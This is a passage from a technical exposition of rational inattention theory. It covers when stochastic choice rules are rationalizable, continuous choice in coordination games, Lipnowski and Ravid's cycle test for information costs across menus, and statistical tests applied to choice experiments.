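Under the rule $s_1(\omega)=\omega$, the probability of action 1 also falls to zero, but more slowly. Here $p_1=0.5$, and the required gain is $\ln[\omega/(1-\omega)]$. This gain is unbounded in both directions, but its absolute value averages $2\ln 2\approx 1.39$, so the rule is rationalizable. By the same argument about small changes, no other gain rationalizes the rule, so bounded payoffs can't.

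The two examples suggest that, with mutual information, a rule is rationalizable exactly when $\ln s_a(\omega)$ has a finite average for every action the agent uses. If these averages are finite, the payoffs $\ln(s_a/p_a)$ are integrable and the proof above applies, with a low enough payoff for any unused action. Conversely, suppose that integrable payoffs make the rule optimal. Then the agent takes every action it uses with positive probability in almost every state, and small changes to the rule show that $\ln s_a-\ln s_b$ must be integrable for any two of these actions. With $n$ actions in use, the most likely one in each state has a probability of at least $1/n$, so the logarithm of that probability is bounded. Since the differences are integrable, $\ln s_a$ must then have a finite average for every action in use.

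With infinitely many states, a rationalizable rule can also be very close to one that is not rationalizable. Multiplying $s_1(\omega)=\omega$ by $e^{-1/\omega}$ in states below 0.001 changes no choice probability by more than 0.001, but $\ln s_1$ no longer has a finite average.

Lipnowski and Ravid's Proposition 8 tells us, for any cost, when bounded payoffs are enough. Measure the distance between two rules by the average change in choice probabilities, $\lVert t-s\rVert_1=\sum_a\mathbb E|t_a-s_a|$. No bounded payoffs make an affordable rule $s$ optimal exactly when

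$$\inf_{t\ne s}\frac{\kappa(t)-\kappa(s)}{\lVert t-s\rVert_1}=-\infty,$$

where $t$ ranges over the affordable rules. (The main text of their April 2023 version prints the difference in costs the other way round, but the lemma in its appendix has the correct sign.) If no payoff exceeds $K$ in absolute value, moving from $s$ to $t$ can lose at most $K\lVert t-s\rVert_1$ in gross payoff. When the cost can fall faster than this for every $K$, the agent always has a reason to move. The converse, that a limit on the steepness guarantees suitable bounded payoffs, follows from a duality theorem that David Gale proved in 1967.

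For $s_1(\omega)=\omega$, suppose the agent raises the probability to $\varepsilon$ wherever it is lower. The distance is $\varepsilon^2$, and the saving is about $\varepsilon^2\left[\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\tfrac14\right]$. The saving per unit of distance is 2.55 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 4.86 when $\varepsilon=0.0001$, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

Other ways of measuring distance give tests for other kinds of payoffs. If we use the root-mean-square change, the steepness is limited exactly when payoffs with finite variance can rationalize the rule. Another distance gives the test for payoffs that change at a limited rate as the state changes. The method doesn't directly cover continuous payoffs, because they lack a property that the proof needs. The table applies these distinctions to four rules under mutual information.

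| Probability of action 1 | Required gain near $\omega=0$ | Payoffs that make the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(e^{-1/\omega},0.01)$ | Constant at $-2.86$ | Bounded |
| $\omega$ | Like $\ln\omega$ | Unbounded, with finite variance |
| $e^{-1/\sqrt\omega}$ | Like $-1/\sqrt\omega$ | Integrable, with infinite variance |
| $e^{-1/\omega}$ | Like $-1/\omega$ | None that are integrable |

### Continuous choice

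When neighbouring states look alike, we expect choice probabilities to change gradually from one to the next. Mutual information does not ensure this, as the earlier example with 40 to 60 red balls showed. With $\theta=1$ and a reward of 2 for saying correctly whether more than half of the area is red, the probability of answering "more" jumps from 0.12 to 0.88 as the red share passes one half.

Morris and Yang (2021), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, study this problem because it affects how many equilibria a game has. In their game, many players decide whether to invest, and the return rises with both the state $\omega$ and the share $l$ of other players who invest. Suppose the return is $\omega+l-1$ and not investing pays zero. The state can now also lie below 0 or above 1. If everyone knows $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everyone invests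 and another in which nobody does.

Suppose players can now learn about the state at a very small cost. If everyone else switches abruptly to investing at some cutoff $k$ between 0 and 1, the return jumps there from $k-1$, a loss, to $k$, a gain, so each player wants to switch at exactly the same point. When the cost is based on mutual information, distinguishing states just below $k$ from states just above it costs little, so many different cutoffs can be equilibria.

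If each player's probability of investing has to rise continuously, the share who invest passes through every value from 0 to 1 near the cutoff. A player can shift the whole rule slightly to the left or right. In equilibrium such a shift must not pay, so the return must average zero over the states where the probability is rising. As information becomes cheap, these states all lie close to $k$, and the average return approaches

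$$\int_0^1(k+l-1)\,dl=k-\tfrac12.$$

The only possible cutoff is therefore one half. This argument assumes that a slight shift in the rule hardly changes its cost, a condition Morris and Yang call translation insensitivity. They show more generally that players invest when investing is the best response to a uniform belief about the share of others who invest.

Rigos (2022), in *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab*, tested the idea with a two-player investment game in which a minimal change in the display prompted either continuous or discontinuous strategies. When participants used continuous strategies, their average behaviour fitted the risk-dominant equilibrium, the only one the theory allows in that case. When they used discontinuous strategies, for which the theory allows several equilibria, their average behaviour was closer to the equilibrium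 with the highest payoffs.

Morris and Yang's main condition on the cost is *infeasible perfect discrimination*, under which every discontinuous rule has infinite cost. Lipnowski and Ravid's Proposition 2 shows that no weaker condition can guarantee continuous choice for all integrable payoffs, because *every rationalizable rule is continuous if and only if every affordable rule is continuous*. By Proposition 1, every affordable rule is a uniform limit of rationalizable ones, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. So if any discontinuous rule is affordable, some discontinuous rule is optimal for some payoffs. This happens, for instance, whenever the agent can afford a signal that reveals the state with a small fixed probability and otherwise reveals nothing.

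An observer who assumes bounded payoffs can avoid infinite costs. By Proposition 8, choice is continuous for all bounded payoffs exactly when the cost is infinitely steep, in the sense above, at every discontinuous rule with finite cost. Morris and Yang had proposed a similar condition, *expensive perfect discrimination*, which they use for payoffs that are monotone as well as bounded. It requires the cost to fall infinitely steeply towards absolutely continuous rules, a slightly narrower class than continuous ones. Lipnowski and Ravid allow the steep fall to be in any direction, which makes their condition necessary as well as sufficient.

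One of Morris and Yang's examples shows how the size of the payoffs matters. The cost adds up, over all pairs of states, how differently the signals behave in the two states, and weights each pair by $|\omega-\omega'|^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ makes nearby states relatively harder to tell apart. Consider a rule that takes action 1 with probability 0.3 below one half and 0.8 above it. The number of pairs that lie on opposite sides of the jump at a small distance $x$ from each other is proportional to $x$, so their total cost is proportional to

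$$\int_0 x\cdot x^{-\alpha}\,dx,$$

which is infinite exactly when $\alpha\ge2$. This is the value from which Morris and Yang find that discontinuous rules are infeasible.

When $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the jump has a finite information cost, but the agent can reduce that cost by smoothing the jump near one half. At distance $x$ from the jump, the saving per unit change in probability grows like $x^{1-\alpha}$ as $x$ shrinks. For the jump to be optimal, the gain from the right action must grow at the same rate. With $\alpha=1.5$, the gain must be ten times as large at a distance of 0.0001 as at 0.01. Such payoffs are integrable but unbounded. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the saving stays bounded, and bounded payoffs can make the jump optimal.

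### Subgradients of the cost of a posterior

With finitely many states and a posterior-separable cost, Caplin, Dean and Leahy showed that a rule is rationalizable exactly when $c$ has a subgradient at every revealed posterior. One direction still holds with infinitely many states. If $c$ has these subgradients, the rule is rationalizable because we can use them to construct integrable payoffs. Lipnowski and Ravid extend this direction to costs that are only locally posterior-separable, but they leave open whether the converse holds. A rationalizable rule might therefore reveal a posterior at which $c$ has no subgradient. The finite-state proof uses a duality theorem that may fail with infinitely many states unless the problem satisfies further regularity conditions.

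By the criterion above, there is no counterexample when the cost is mutual information. At the revealed posterior of action $a$, the function $\ln(s_a/p_a)$ is a subgradient of $c$ whenever it is integrable, and it is integrable for every action that a rationalizable rule uses.

The general question still appears to be open. The August 2026 version of *Modeling information acquisition* lists several papers that derive optimality conditions from subgradients of $c$ and adds a dual version of these conditions, but assumes finitely many states throughout.

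### Infinitely many actions

The results so far allow infinitely many states but only finitely many actions. In many economic problems, the action is a continuous quantity, such as a price or an amount to save. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) extends the main results on mutual information to this case when payoffs are known.

Engh splits the agent's problem into two steps. The first fixes the overall distribution of actions, $\nu$, and finds the best way to match actions with states. This is the Schrödinger bridge problem, which always has exactly one solution. The second step chooses the best $\nu$. At the optimum, the choice probabilities follow Matějka and McKay's formula, with an integral over $\nu$ in place of the sum over actions. An optimal policy exists if the set of actions is compact and payoffs never jump downwards at the limit of a sequence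 of actions. Engh concludes that a model with a fine grid of actions is a valid substitute for one with a continuum.

Engh requires payoffs to be bounded above but does not require them to be integrable, so Engh's model allows the payoffs $\ln(s_a/p_a)$ that the rule $e^{-1/\omega}$ needs. These are at most 0.91 for action 1 and 0.16 for action 0. The earlier proof of optimality still works, although some alternatives, such as always taking action 1, now have an expected payoff of minus infinity. The agent avoids this loss because it takes action 1 so rarely in low states that the losses there have a finite average. An observer who allows such payoffs would therefore accept a rule that Lipnowski and Ravid's definition excludes. The rule $0.25+0.5\,\omega$ still fails under the greatest-difference cost even with these payoffs, because the gain from action 1 would have to be zero in almost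 every state.

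## Using several menus to test a cost without knowing the payoffs

An observer who knows the information cost but not the payoffs can explain almost any choices from one menu by picking payoffs to fit. This is much harder with two menus if each action's payoffs don't depend on what else is on the menu, because the same payoffs must then explain the choices from both.

The earlier participant with Csiszár information was right 75% of the time when choosing between the two guesses. When the menu also included a button that paid a sure amount, this participant pressed it in about half the rounds and was right in 77% of the others. An observer who sees these choices but doesn't know the rewards can test a mutual information cost, starting with $\theta=1$. Under this cost, the choices from the first menu imply that taking $a_1$ rather than $a_2$ gains $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ when 49 balls are red,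 while those from the second imply a gain of $\ln(0.77/0.23)=1.21$. Mutual information can explain the choices from either menu alone but not from both, because the gain should be the same in each. Changing $\theta$ multiplies both figures by the same factor, so the observer can reject mutual information at every $\theta$.

### Costs without kinks

This argument works only if we can infer exact payoff differences from choices. We may be unable to if the cost has a kink, as in the earlier example where 80% accuracy was optimal at any reward from 20 to 80. Lipnowski and Ravid rule out such kinks with a condition they call *iterative differentiability*, which has two parts.

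The first is that small changes to the agent's policy must change the cost as they would under a posterior-separable cost. If the agent moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the way from policy $p$ to policy $p'$, the cost must change by approximately

$$\varepsilon\Big[\sum_\mu p'(\mu)\,c(\mu)-\sum_\mu p(\mu)\,c(\mu)\Big]$$

for some convex function $c$. If the cost is posterior-separable, the same $c$ works at every policy. For the square of mutual information, $c$ depends on the policy, because each further unit of information costs more when the agent is already learning a lot.

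Second, $c$ must have a single tangent plane at each posterior the agent reaches. We write $\nabla c_\mu(\omega)$ for the height of the tangent plane at $\mu$, measured at the point where state $\omega$ is certain. For mutual information, when $\mu$ is the revealed posterior of action $a$, this height is $\theta\ln[s_a(\omega)/p_a]$, the same expression that gave the supporting payoffs for a single menu.

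Smooth posterior-separable costs, their squares and their higher powers meet both requirements. The maximum of two posterior-separable costs can fail the first requirement at policies where the two costs are equal.

### The first-order condition

Lipnowski and Ravid's Proposition 3 uses these tangents to say exactly which payoffs make a rule optimal. It applies when the agent takes every action on the menu at least sometimes and every policy with finitely many posteriors has a finite cost. A rule $s$ is then optimal for payoffs $u$ if and only if there are functions $\lambda(\omega)$ and $\gamma_a(\omega)\ge0$ such that, for every action,

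$$u_a(\omega)=\nabla c_{\mu_a}(\omega)+\lambda(\omega)-\gamma_a(\omega),\qquad \gamma_a(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)=0.$$

Shifting a little probability towards action $a$ in state $\omega$ adds, per unit of probability, $u_a(\omega)$ to the gross payoff and $\nabla c_{\mu_a}(\omega)$ to the information cost. The highest value of $u_a(\omega) - \nabla c_{\mu_a}(\omega)$ across actions is $\lambda(\omega)$, and $\gamma_a(\omega)$ is the amount by which action $a$ falls short of it. The agent should therefore take action $a$ in state $\omega$ only if $\gamma_a(\omega) = 0$. Because the cost of a choice rule is convex, a rule that no small change can improve is optimal.

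If the agent takes every action in every state, all the shortfalls are zero, and the observer knows the payoffs up to $\lambda(\omega)$.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost is infinite for policies that rule out a state, so it does not meet the finiteness requirement. Lipnowski and Ravid show that it is enough for the cost to be finite near the revealed policy.

### Predicting choices from smaller menus

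Once the observer has recovered the payoffs from a large menu, the information cost determines which rules are optimal when some actions are removed from that menu. A rule yields *unique subset predictions* if all the payoffs that make it optimal in the full menu lead to the same single optimal rule in each smaller menu.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove (Theorem 2) that rules with this property are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any choice rule. With finitely many states, two rules are close if all their choice probabilities are nearly the same. With infinitely many, "close" has a weaker meaning, which is that the two rules earn nearly the same expected payoff under each payoff function in any finite list chosen in advance.

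The theorem keeps the three assumptions of Theorem 1, including that more information always costs strictly more. It also requires every policy with finitely many posteriors to have a finite cost. The cost must be iteratively differentiable at any such policy that never rules out a state, and it must fall infinitely steeply as the agent starts to give up information that rules out a state. Mutual information satisfies all of these assumptions when there are at least as many states as actions.

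The proof begins by showing that ties are rare. A line can touch a convex curve from below at more than one point only if the curve has a straight segment with the same slope, and a convex curve has at most countably many straight segments. Similarly, with finitely many states, the payoff functions that have more than one optimal rule form a set of measure zero. Since a finite menu has finitely many submenus, one arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can remove the ties from all of them.

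For any rule, Theorem 1 provides a nearby rule that uses every action and is uniquely optimal for some payoffs. Changing those payoffs slightly to remove ties in the submenus moves the optimal rule only slightly. The infinite steepness ensures that the new rule uses every action in every state, so the observer can recover its payoffs up to $\lambda(\omega)$ and predict a single rule for each submenu.

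Some rules remain exceptions. For example, if a screen has two identical buttons for $a_1$ and the experimenter removes everything else, any mixture of the two is optimal, so the observer can't predict which one the participant will use. The theorem also works only from larger menus to smaller ones, because the observer can't learn anything about the payoffs of $z$ from choices between $x$ and $y$.

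### The cycle test

Suppose an observer has data from several menus and wants to know whether a particular cost could have produced all the data. Assume for now that the agent takes every available action with positive probability in every state. Lipnowski and Ravid's test then has four steps.

1. For each menu $B$ and action $a$ in it, calculate the revealed posterior $\mu_a^B$ and the *marginal cost term* $f_{a,B}(\omega)=\nabla c^B_{\mu_a^B}(\omega)$, where $c^B$ is the function $c$ for the policy revealed in that menu.
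2. Draw a graph with one point for each action and one for each menu. Draw a line between an action and a menu if the agent sometimes takes the action there.
3. Find a *cycle basis*, which is a smallest set of cycles from which one can build every other cycle by adding and subtracting.
4. Go round each cycle in the basis. Whenever the route passes from action $a$ through menu $B$ to action $b$, add $f_{b,B}(\omega)-f_{a,B}(\omega)$. The total must be zero in every state.

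If the cost satisfies the finiteness and smoothness conditions, the data pass the test exactly when a single payoff function makes the observed choices optimal in every menu. The test uses cycles, as NIAC does, but each cycle gives an equation for every state instead of an inequality. Unlike this test, NIAC requires known payoffs and does not assume a particular cost.

The number of cycles in a basis is the number of lines, minus the number of points, plus the number of separate pieces in the graph. You can find a basis by removing lines that belong to cycles, one at a time, until no cycles remain. For each removed line, putting back only that line creates exactly one cycle, and these cycles form a basis.

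A single menu has no cycles, so the test cannot reject anything from it. The menus $\{x,y\}$ and $\{y,z\}$ also give no cycles, since they have four lines, five points and one piece. Adding a menu of $m$ actions that are already connected to one another adds $m$ lines and one point, so it adds $m-1$ cycles. Each cycle gives one equation in each state, so the new menu adds as many equations per state as it has choice probabilities that can vary independently.

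### Why the terms must sum to zero

When the agent takes every action in every state, the first-order condition becomes

$$f_{a,B}(\omega)=u_a(\omega)-\lambda_B(\omega).$$

The payoff $u_a$ is the same in every menu that contains $a$, and $\lambda_B$ is the same for every action in menu $B$. Passing from $a$ through $B$ to $b$ therefore adds $u_b(\omega)-u_a(\omega)$. A cycle returns to the action where it started, so these payoff differences sum to zero.

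Lipnowski and Ravid compare this with an electrical circuit. The points of the graph are junctions, $u_a$ and $\lambda_B$ are their potentials, and $f_{a,B}$ is the voltage between action $a$ and menu $B$. The voltages around any closed loop sum to zero, which is Kirchhoff's voltage law. Conversely, if a set of voltages satisfies this law, some set of potentials produces them.

The same construction gives the payoffs. In each connected piece of the graph, the observer sets one action's payoff to zero and adds up the payoff differences along a path to each other action. Because the differences around every cycle sum to zero, all paths to an action give the same payoff. The observer does this separately for each state because the marginal cost terms differ across states.

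### An example with three actions

Lipnowski and Ravid illustrate the test with three actions, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and three equally likely states. The observer sees choices from the full menu and from two of the pairs. The last column of the table gives the marginal cost terms, $\ln[s_a(\omega)/p_a]$, for mutual information with $\theta=1$.

| Menu | Action | Probability in states 1, 2, 3 | Overall probability | Marginal cost term in states 1, 2, 3 |
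|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | $x$ | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/3 | −0.511, 0.182, 0.182 |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | $y$ | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 1/3 | 0.182, −0.511, 0.182 |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | $z$ | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.182, 0.182, −0.511 |
| $\{x,y\}$ | $x$ | 1/3, 2/3, 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.405, 0.288, 0 |
| $\{x,y\}$ | $y$ | 2/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.288, −0.405, 0 |
| $\{y,z\}$ | $y$ | 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2 | 0, −0.405, 0.288 |
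| $\{y,z\}$ | $z$ | 1/2, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 0, 0.288, −0.405 |

The graph is connected and has seven lines, one for each row, and six points, so a basis contains $7-6+1=2$ cycles. One goes from $x$ through $\{x,y\}$ to $y$ and back through $\{x,y,z\}$ to $x$. The other goes from $y$ through $\{x,y,z\}$ to $z$ and back through $\{y,z\}$ to $y$. A third cycle visits all three menus, but it equals the first cycle minus the second, because the line between $y$ and $\{x,y,z\}$ cancels.

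For the first cycle in state 1, the sum is

$$\Big[\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2}-\ln\frac{1/3}{1/2}\Big]+\Big[\ln\frac{1/5}{1/3}-\ln\frac{2/5}{1/3}\Big]=\ln2-\ln2=0.$$

The same calculation for both cycles in all three states gives six equations.

| Cycle | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x\to y$ in $\{x,y\}$, $y\to x$ in $\{x,y,z\}$ | $0.693-0.693=0$ | $-0.693+0.693=0$ | $0+0=0$ |
| $y\to z$ in $\{x,y,z\}$, $z\to y$ in $\{y,z\}$ | $0+0=0$ | $0.693-0.693=0$ | $-0.693+0.693=0$ |

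All six hold, and they would at any other $\theta$, so mutual information can explain the data.

The observer can also recover the payoffs. With $\theta=1$, $x$ pays 0.693 less than the other two actions in state 1, as does $y$ in state 2 and $z$ in state 3. The observer can use these payoffs to predict that, in the unseen menu $\{x,z\}$, the agent will take $x$ with probability 1/3 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2 and 2/3 in state 3.

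Unlike the likelihood-ratio condition, the cycle test does not require experimenters to pay in probability points or to assume that participants value money in proportion to the amount.

### Other costs with the same data

The observer can run the same data through other costs. Lipnowski and Ravid consider mutual information raised to a power $k>1$. If $M_B$ is the mutual information of the choices in menu $B$, the marginal cost terms become

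$$f_{a,B}(\omega)=k\,M_B^{\,k-1}\ln\frac{s^B_a(\omega)}{p^B_a}.$$

$M_B$ is 0.0437 in the full menu and 0.0378 in $\{x,y\}$. Since the agent learns more in the full menu, the factor in front of the logarithm is larger there. In state 1, the first cycle sums to

$$k\,(0.0378^{\,k-1}-0.0437^{\,k-1})\ln2,$$

which is negative for every $k>1$. These data therefore rule out every such power.

The quadratic cost from earlier sections also fails. Its marginal cost terms for $y$ and $x$ differ by twice the difference in their revealed posteriors. In state 1, the gap between the terms is $2\times(2/5-1/5)=0.400$ in the full menu but $2\times(4/9-2/9)=0.444$ in $\{x,y\}$.

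The table shows how much higher the payoff from $y$ would have to be than the payoff from $x$ in state 1 under each cost. The last column gives the probability of choosing $y$ from $\{x,y\}$ in state 1, as predicted from the full menu. The observed probability is 66.7%.

| Information cost | Payoff gap from the full menu | Payoff gap from $\{x,y\}$ | Predicted probability of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
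| Mutual information, $\theta=1$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 66.7% |
| Square of mutual information | 0.061 | 0.052 | 67.5% |
| Quadratic | 0.400 | 0.444 | 65.0% |

With exact probabilities, the test distinguishes the three costs. But their predictions differ by less than three percentage points, so an experimenter would need a lot of data to tell them apart.

An observer who knows only that the cost belongs to some class can test each member in turn. For the log-likelihood-ratio cost, Lipnowski and Ravid show that the example data fit if and only if the coefficients are symmetric. The coefficient on evidence for state 1 over state 2 when state 1 is true must equal the coefficient on evidence for state 2 over state 1 when state 2 is true, and the same holds for every other pair. The coefficients may still differ between pairs, and the data cannot distinguish any of these symmetric costs from mutual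 information.

The number of states also affects which costs the test can distinguish. Suppose there are only two states, as in the ball task, and the menus have only the two guesses in common. Under any posterior-separable cost with a smooth and strictly convex $c$, a given pair of payoff gaps between the guesses is compatible with only one pair of posteriors. So whichever of these costs the observer is testing, the data pass exactly when each guess has the same revealed posterior in both menus. The change from 75% to 77% accuracy in the opening example therefore rejects both the quadratic cost and mutual information, while both would have passed if accuracy had stayed at 75%.

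### Actions that the agent never chooses

If the agent never takes one of the actions available in a menu, passing the test is necessary but no longer sufficient. The graph has no line for that action in that menu, so the test doesn't account for why the agent avoids it.

In an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, adapted to the ball task, a participant choosing between the two guesses is right 70% of the time in each state. When the experimenter adds a third button, the participant always chooses $a_1$. The graph has no cycles, so the data pass the test automatically.

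Yet no payoffs can explain both sets of choices if more information always costs strictly more. If always taking $a_1$ is optimal with three buttons, it must also be optimal with two, since the smaller menu only removes alternatives. But the participant's two-button choices depend on the state, and under such a cost they can be optimal only if no other rule is, as shown earlier, so the two sets of choices can't both be optimal.

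For mutual information, the observer can catch this violation by adding the earlier inequality for unchosen actions. The first menu implies that $a_2$ pays $0.847\,\theta$ less than $a_1$ when 49 balls are red and $0.847\,\theta$ more when 51 are. In the second menu, the posterior after $a_1$ is the prior, so the sum in the inequality for $a_2$ is

$$0.5\,e^{-0.847}+0.5\,e^{0.847}=1.38.$$

This is above the limit of 1, so at these payoffs the participant should not have ignored the screen.

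### Actions that the agent avoids in some states

The opposite problem arises when the agent takes every available action in each menu but never takes some of them in certain states. Passing is then sufficient but not necessary, because the test treats the shortfalls $\gamma_a(\omega)$ as zero even though they may be positive.

Lipnowski and Ravid give an example with actions 0, ½ and 1 and states 0 and 1. The agent faces each pair of actions, learns the state for certain, and takes the lower number in state 0 and the higher in state 1. The cost is the expected value of $\mu(1)^2$, where $\mu(1)$ is the posterior probability of state 1.

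In state 1, the marginal cost term of the higher action exceeds that of the lower by 1 in every pair. Going from 0 to ½, from ½ to 1 and back to 0 gives $1+1-1=1$, so the data fail the test. But the agent never takes the lower action in state 1, so the difference of 1 is only the smallest payoff gap that makes this behaviour optimal. If the gap is at least 1 between 0 and ½, and at least 1 between ½ and 1, then it is at least 2 between 0 and 1, which is consistent with a minimum of 1. Payoffs of $-4(a-\omega)^2$ meet the minimum for every pair in both states, so they explain all the choices.

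The problem cannot arise under mutual information, which already rules out choices of this kind in a single menu.

### Checking fewer cycles

Checking fewer cycles than a basis contains can miss a violation. In the three-action example, the first cycle does not involve the menu $\{y,z\}$. If the agent had chosen $y$ and $z$ equally often from that menu in every state, the first cycle would still sum to zero, but the second would sum to 0.693 in state 2.

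Under the assumptions of Theorem 2, Lipnowski and Ravid's Proposition 4 shows that if a set of cycles does not contain a basis, some data satisfy every equation in the set even though no payoff function explains them. To construct such data, they start from choices that one payoff function explains in every menu. They then change the payoffs slightly from menu to menu, so that the changes cancel around every cycle in the set but not around some other cycle.

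## Testing with estimated choice frequencies, and what experiments have found

The tests above assume that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities. An experimenter has only counts of choices, and must decide whether a violation in the estimated probabilities reflects how people behave or is due to sampling error.

### Collecting the data

To estimate a joint table, the experimenter needs many choices from the same problem. Dean and Neligh gave each participant 50 to 75 rounds of each problem, kept each problem's rounds together, and randomized the order of the problems. They rearranged the balls every round so that nobody could learn to recognize a pattern. Counting the rounds as repetitions of one problem assumes that all arrangements are about equally hard to read. Dean and Neligh think this is reasonable because large clusters of one colour are rare with so many balls.

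The experimenter sets the prior by drawing the state with fixed odds and telling participants those odds. A participant who ignores them can fail NIAS even while responding sensibly to what they see, so every test of the theory also tests whether people take in the stated odds.

Paying in probability points makes the payoffs known for anyone who maximizes expected utility, whatever their attitude to risk. Cash also works in some designs. If a correct answer always pays 10 dollars and a wrong one nothing, the experimenter can set the two utilities at 1 and 0. Points don't help if people distort probabilities, for instance by treating a 5% chance of a prize as worth more than a twentieth of the sure prize. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, acknowledge that they can't separate such distortions from the effect of rewards on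 accuracy without assuming a particular form for them. The distortions don't affect the NIAC test in the ball task, because the test there requires only that participants prefer more points to fewer, but they can affect estimates of $\theta$, which depend on the size of the rewards.

With a fixed number of rounds, an experimenter has to choose between repeating each reward level more often and testing more levels. Dewan and Neligh offered every whole number of points from 1 to 100, once each. This shows how accuracy changes over small steps in the reward, but one round at each level isn't enough to estimate a probability, so they had to fit a curve through the 100 answers.

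### Allowing for chance

If a participant is right in 67% of 50 rounds, the standard error of their estimated accuracy is 6.6 percentage points. If someone's true accuracy is 70% at two different rewards, and they play 50 rounds at each, their estimated accuracy will be lower at the larger reward about 46% of the time. The data, taken at face value, will then violate NIAC.

A researcher can test a condition by looking for significant evidence that it fails or by requiring significant evidence that it holds. Dean and Neligh look for evidence of failure in each individual's data, which are limited, and require evidence that the condition holds in the pooled data. Having few observations therefore makes the individual tests easy to pass and the pooled tests hard to pass.

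Each of the 52 participants in the ball task played 50 rounds at each reward, or 2,600 rounds per reward in total. Some people are consistently better than others, so these rounds aren't all independent. Dean and Neligh allow for this by clustering their standard errors by participant. Caplin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between 67% accuracy at 5 points and 71% at 40. If all the rounds were independent, that difference would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a p-value well below 0.01.

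Dewan and Neligh test NIAS with a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed data to see how much the results could have varied. In their main task, the screen shows between 38 and 42 dots, with each number equally likely, and a participant who gives the right number earns the reward. Under NIAS, when a participant answers "40", 40 must be the most likely true number. For each answer, they draw 499 samples from the rounds in which the participant gave it. The participant passes if, for every answer, that answer is the most common true number in at least 5% of that answer's samples.

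Suppose someone answers "40" in 20 rounds, of which 6 had 40 dots, 8 had 41, and 2 had each of the other numbers. The raw counts violate NIAS. But 40 would be the most common number in about a quarter of the new samples, so the test would not reject because of this answer.

For NIS, Caplin and colleagues use a Wald test. In the ball task, a fixed capacity implies equal accuracy at all four rewards. Let $\hat d$ be the three differences in estimated accuracy between neighbouring rewards, and $\hat V$ the estimated covariance matrix of those differences. The test statistic is

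$$W=\hat d^{\,\top}\hat V^{-1}\hat d.$$

If the true accuracies are equal and the sample is large, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time. This version tests only the equalities and assumes NIAS holds. Rejecting equal accuracy also rejects NIS as a whole.

### Measuring the size of a violation

With enough data, even a trivial difference in accuracy leads to a rejection of NIS, so Caplin and colleagues also measure how large the violation is. Let $Y_i$ be the gross payoff participants earned in problem $i$, and $F_i$ the payoff they would have earned with full information. The *Improvability Difference Index* is

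$$\mathrm{IDI}=\max_{i,j}\frac{G_i(q_j)-Y_i}{F_i},$$

where $G_i(q_j)$ is again the highest gross payoff in problem $i$ with the policy revealed in problem $j$. The *Improvability Efficiency Index*, or IEI, is the largest fraction $\epsilon\le1$ for which $Y_i\ge\epsilon\,G_i(q_j)$ in every comparison. Data that satisfy NIS have an IDI of 0 and an IEI of 1.

The largest relative violation in the ball data occurs when the reward is 5 points. Participants earned 3.34 points and would have earned 3.77 with the information they used when the reward was 95 points. The IDI is therefore $0.43/5=0.086$, and the IEI is $3.34/3.77=0.89$. The paper's summary table gives an IDI of 0.17, but its text and formula give 0.086. When all correct answers in a problem earn the same reward and NIAS holds, the IDI is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, and the IEI is the lowest divided by the highest.

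### What pooling preserves

Averaging people's tables cannot create a violation of NIAS if they share the same payoffs and prior, as shown earlier. The same is true of NIAC. Let $q_i^k$ be the policy revealed by person $k$ in problem $i$, let $w_k$ be that person's share of the pooled data, and let $\bar q_i$ be the policy revealed by the pooled table. If everyone satisfies NIAS and NIAC, then for any cycle of problems

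$$\sum_i G_i(\bar q_i)=\sum_k w_k\sum_i G_i(q_i^k)\;\ge\;\sum_k w_k\sum_i G_i(q_{i+1}^k)\;\ge\;\sum_i G_i(\bar q_{i+1}).$$

The equality holds because, under NIAS, both sides are the average payoff that people actually earned. The first inequality is NIAC for each person. The second holds because the observer finds $G_i(q_{i+1})$ by choosing the best replacement for each action. With separate tables, that replacement can differ from person to person, but with the pooled table it must be the same for everyone who took the same action, so the pooled total can't be higher.

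The same argument, applied to pairs of problems, shows that pooling also preserves NIS. So if the pooled data violate NIS, at least one person must violate it, unless the violation is due to sampling error.

When choices are pooled across people, each person must have the same weight in every problem. Otherwise the pooled data can violate NIAC even if no individual does. Suppose one group is right 80% of the time whatever the reward, but takes part only when the reward is 5 points, and another is right 70% of the time whatever the reward, but takes part only when it is 95. Pooled accuracy then falls from 80% to 70% as the reward rises.

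Pooled data can satisfy NIAC even when one person's data violate it. Suppose that when the reward increases, one person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while another's falls from 80% to 70%, which violates NIAC. Average accuracy still rises from 70% to 80%, so the pooled data satisfy it.

Pooled choices can fail to fit the mutual-information model even when each person's choices fit it, as in the earlier mixture of people with a $\theta$ of 1 and people with a $\theta$ of 190. People with low information costs soon choose almost perfectly and can improve little after that, so average accuracy rises more slowly than the model predicts for any single person.

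### Whether people adjust what they learn

Caplin and Dean ran three experiments with students at New York University. Each student took part in only one experiment and faced four problems, 50 times each.

In the first experiment, 46 students judged whether 49 or 51 balls were red, for rewards of $2, $10, $20 or $30. They learned more when the reward was higher. This test depends only on the order of the rewards, so cash payments were adequate.

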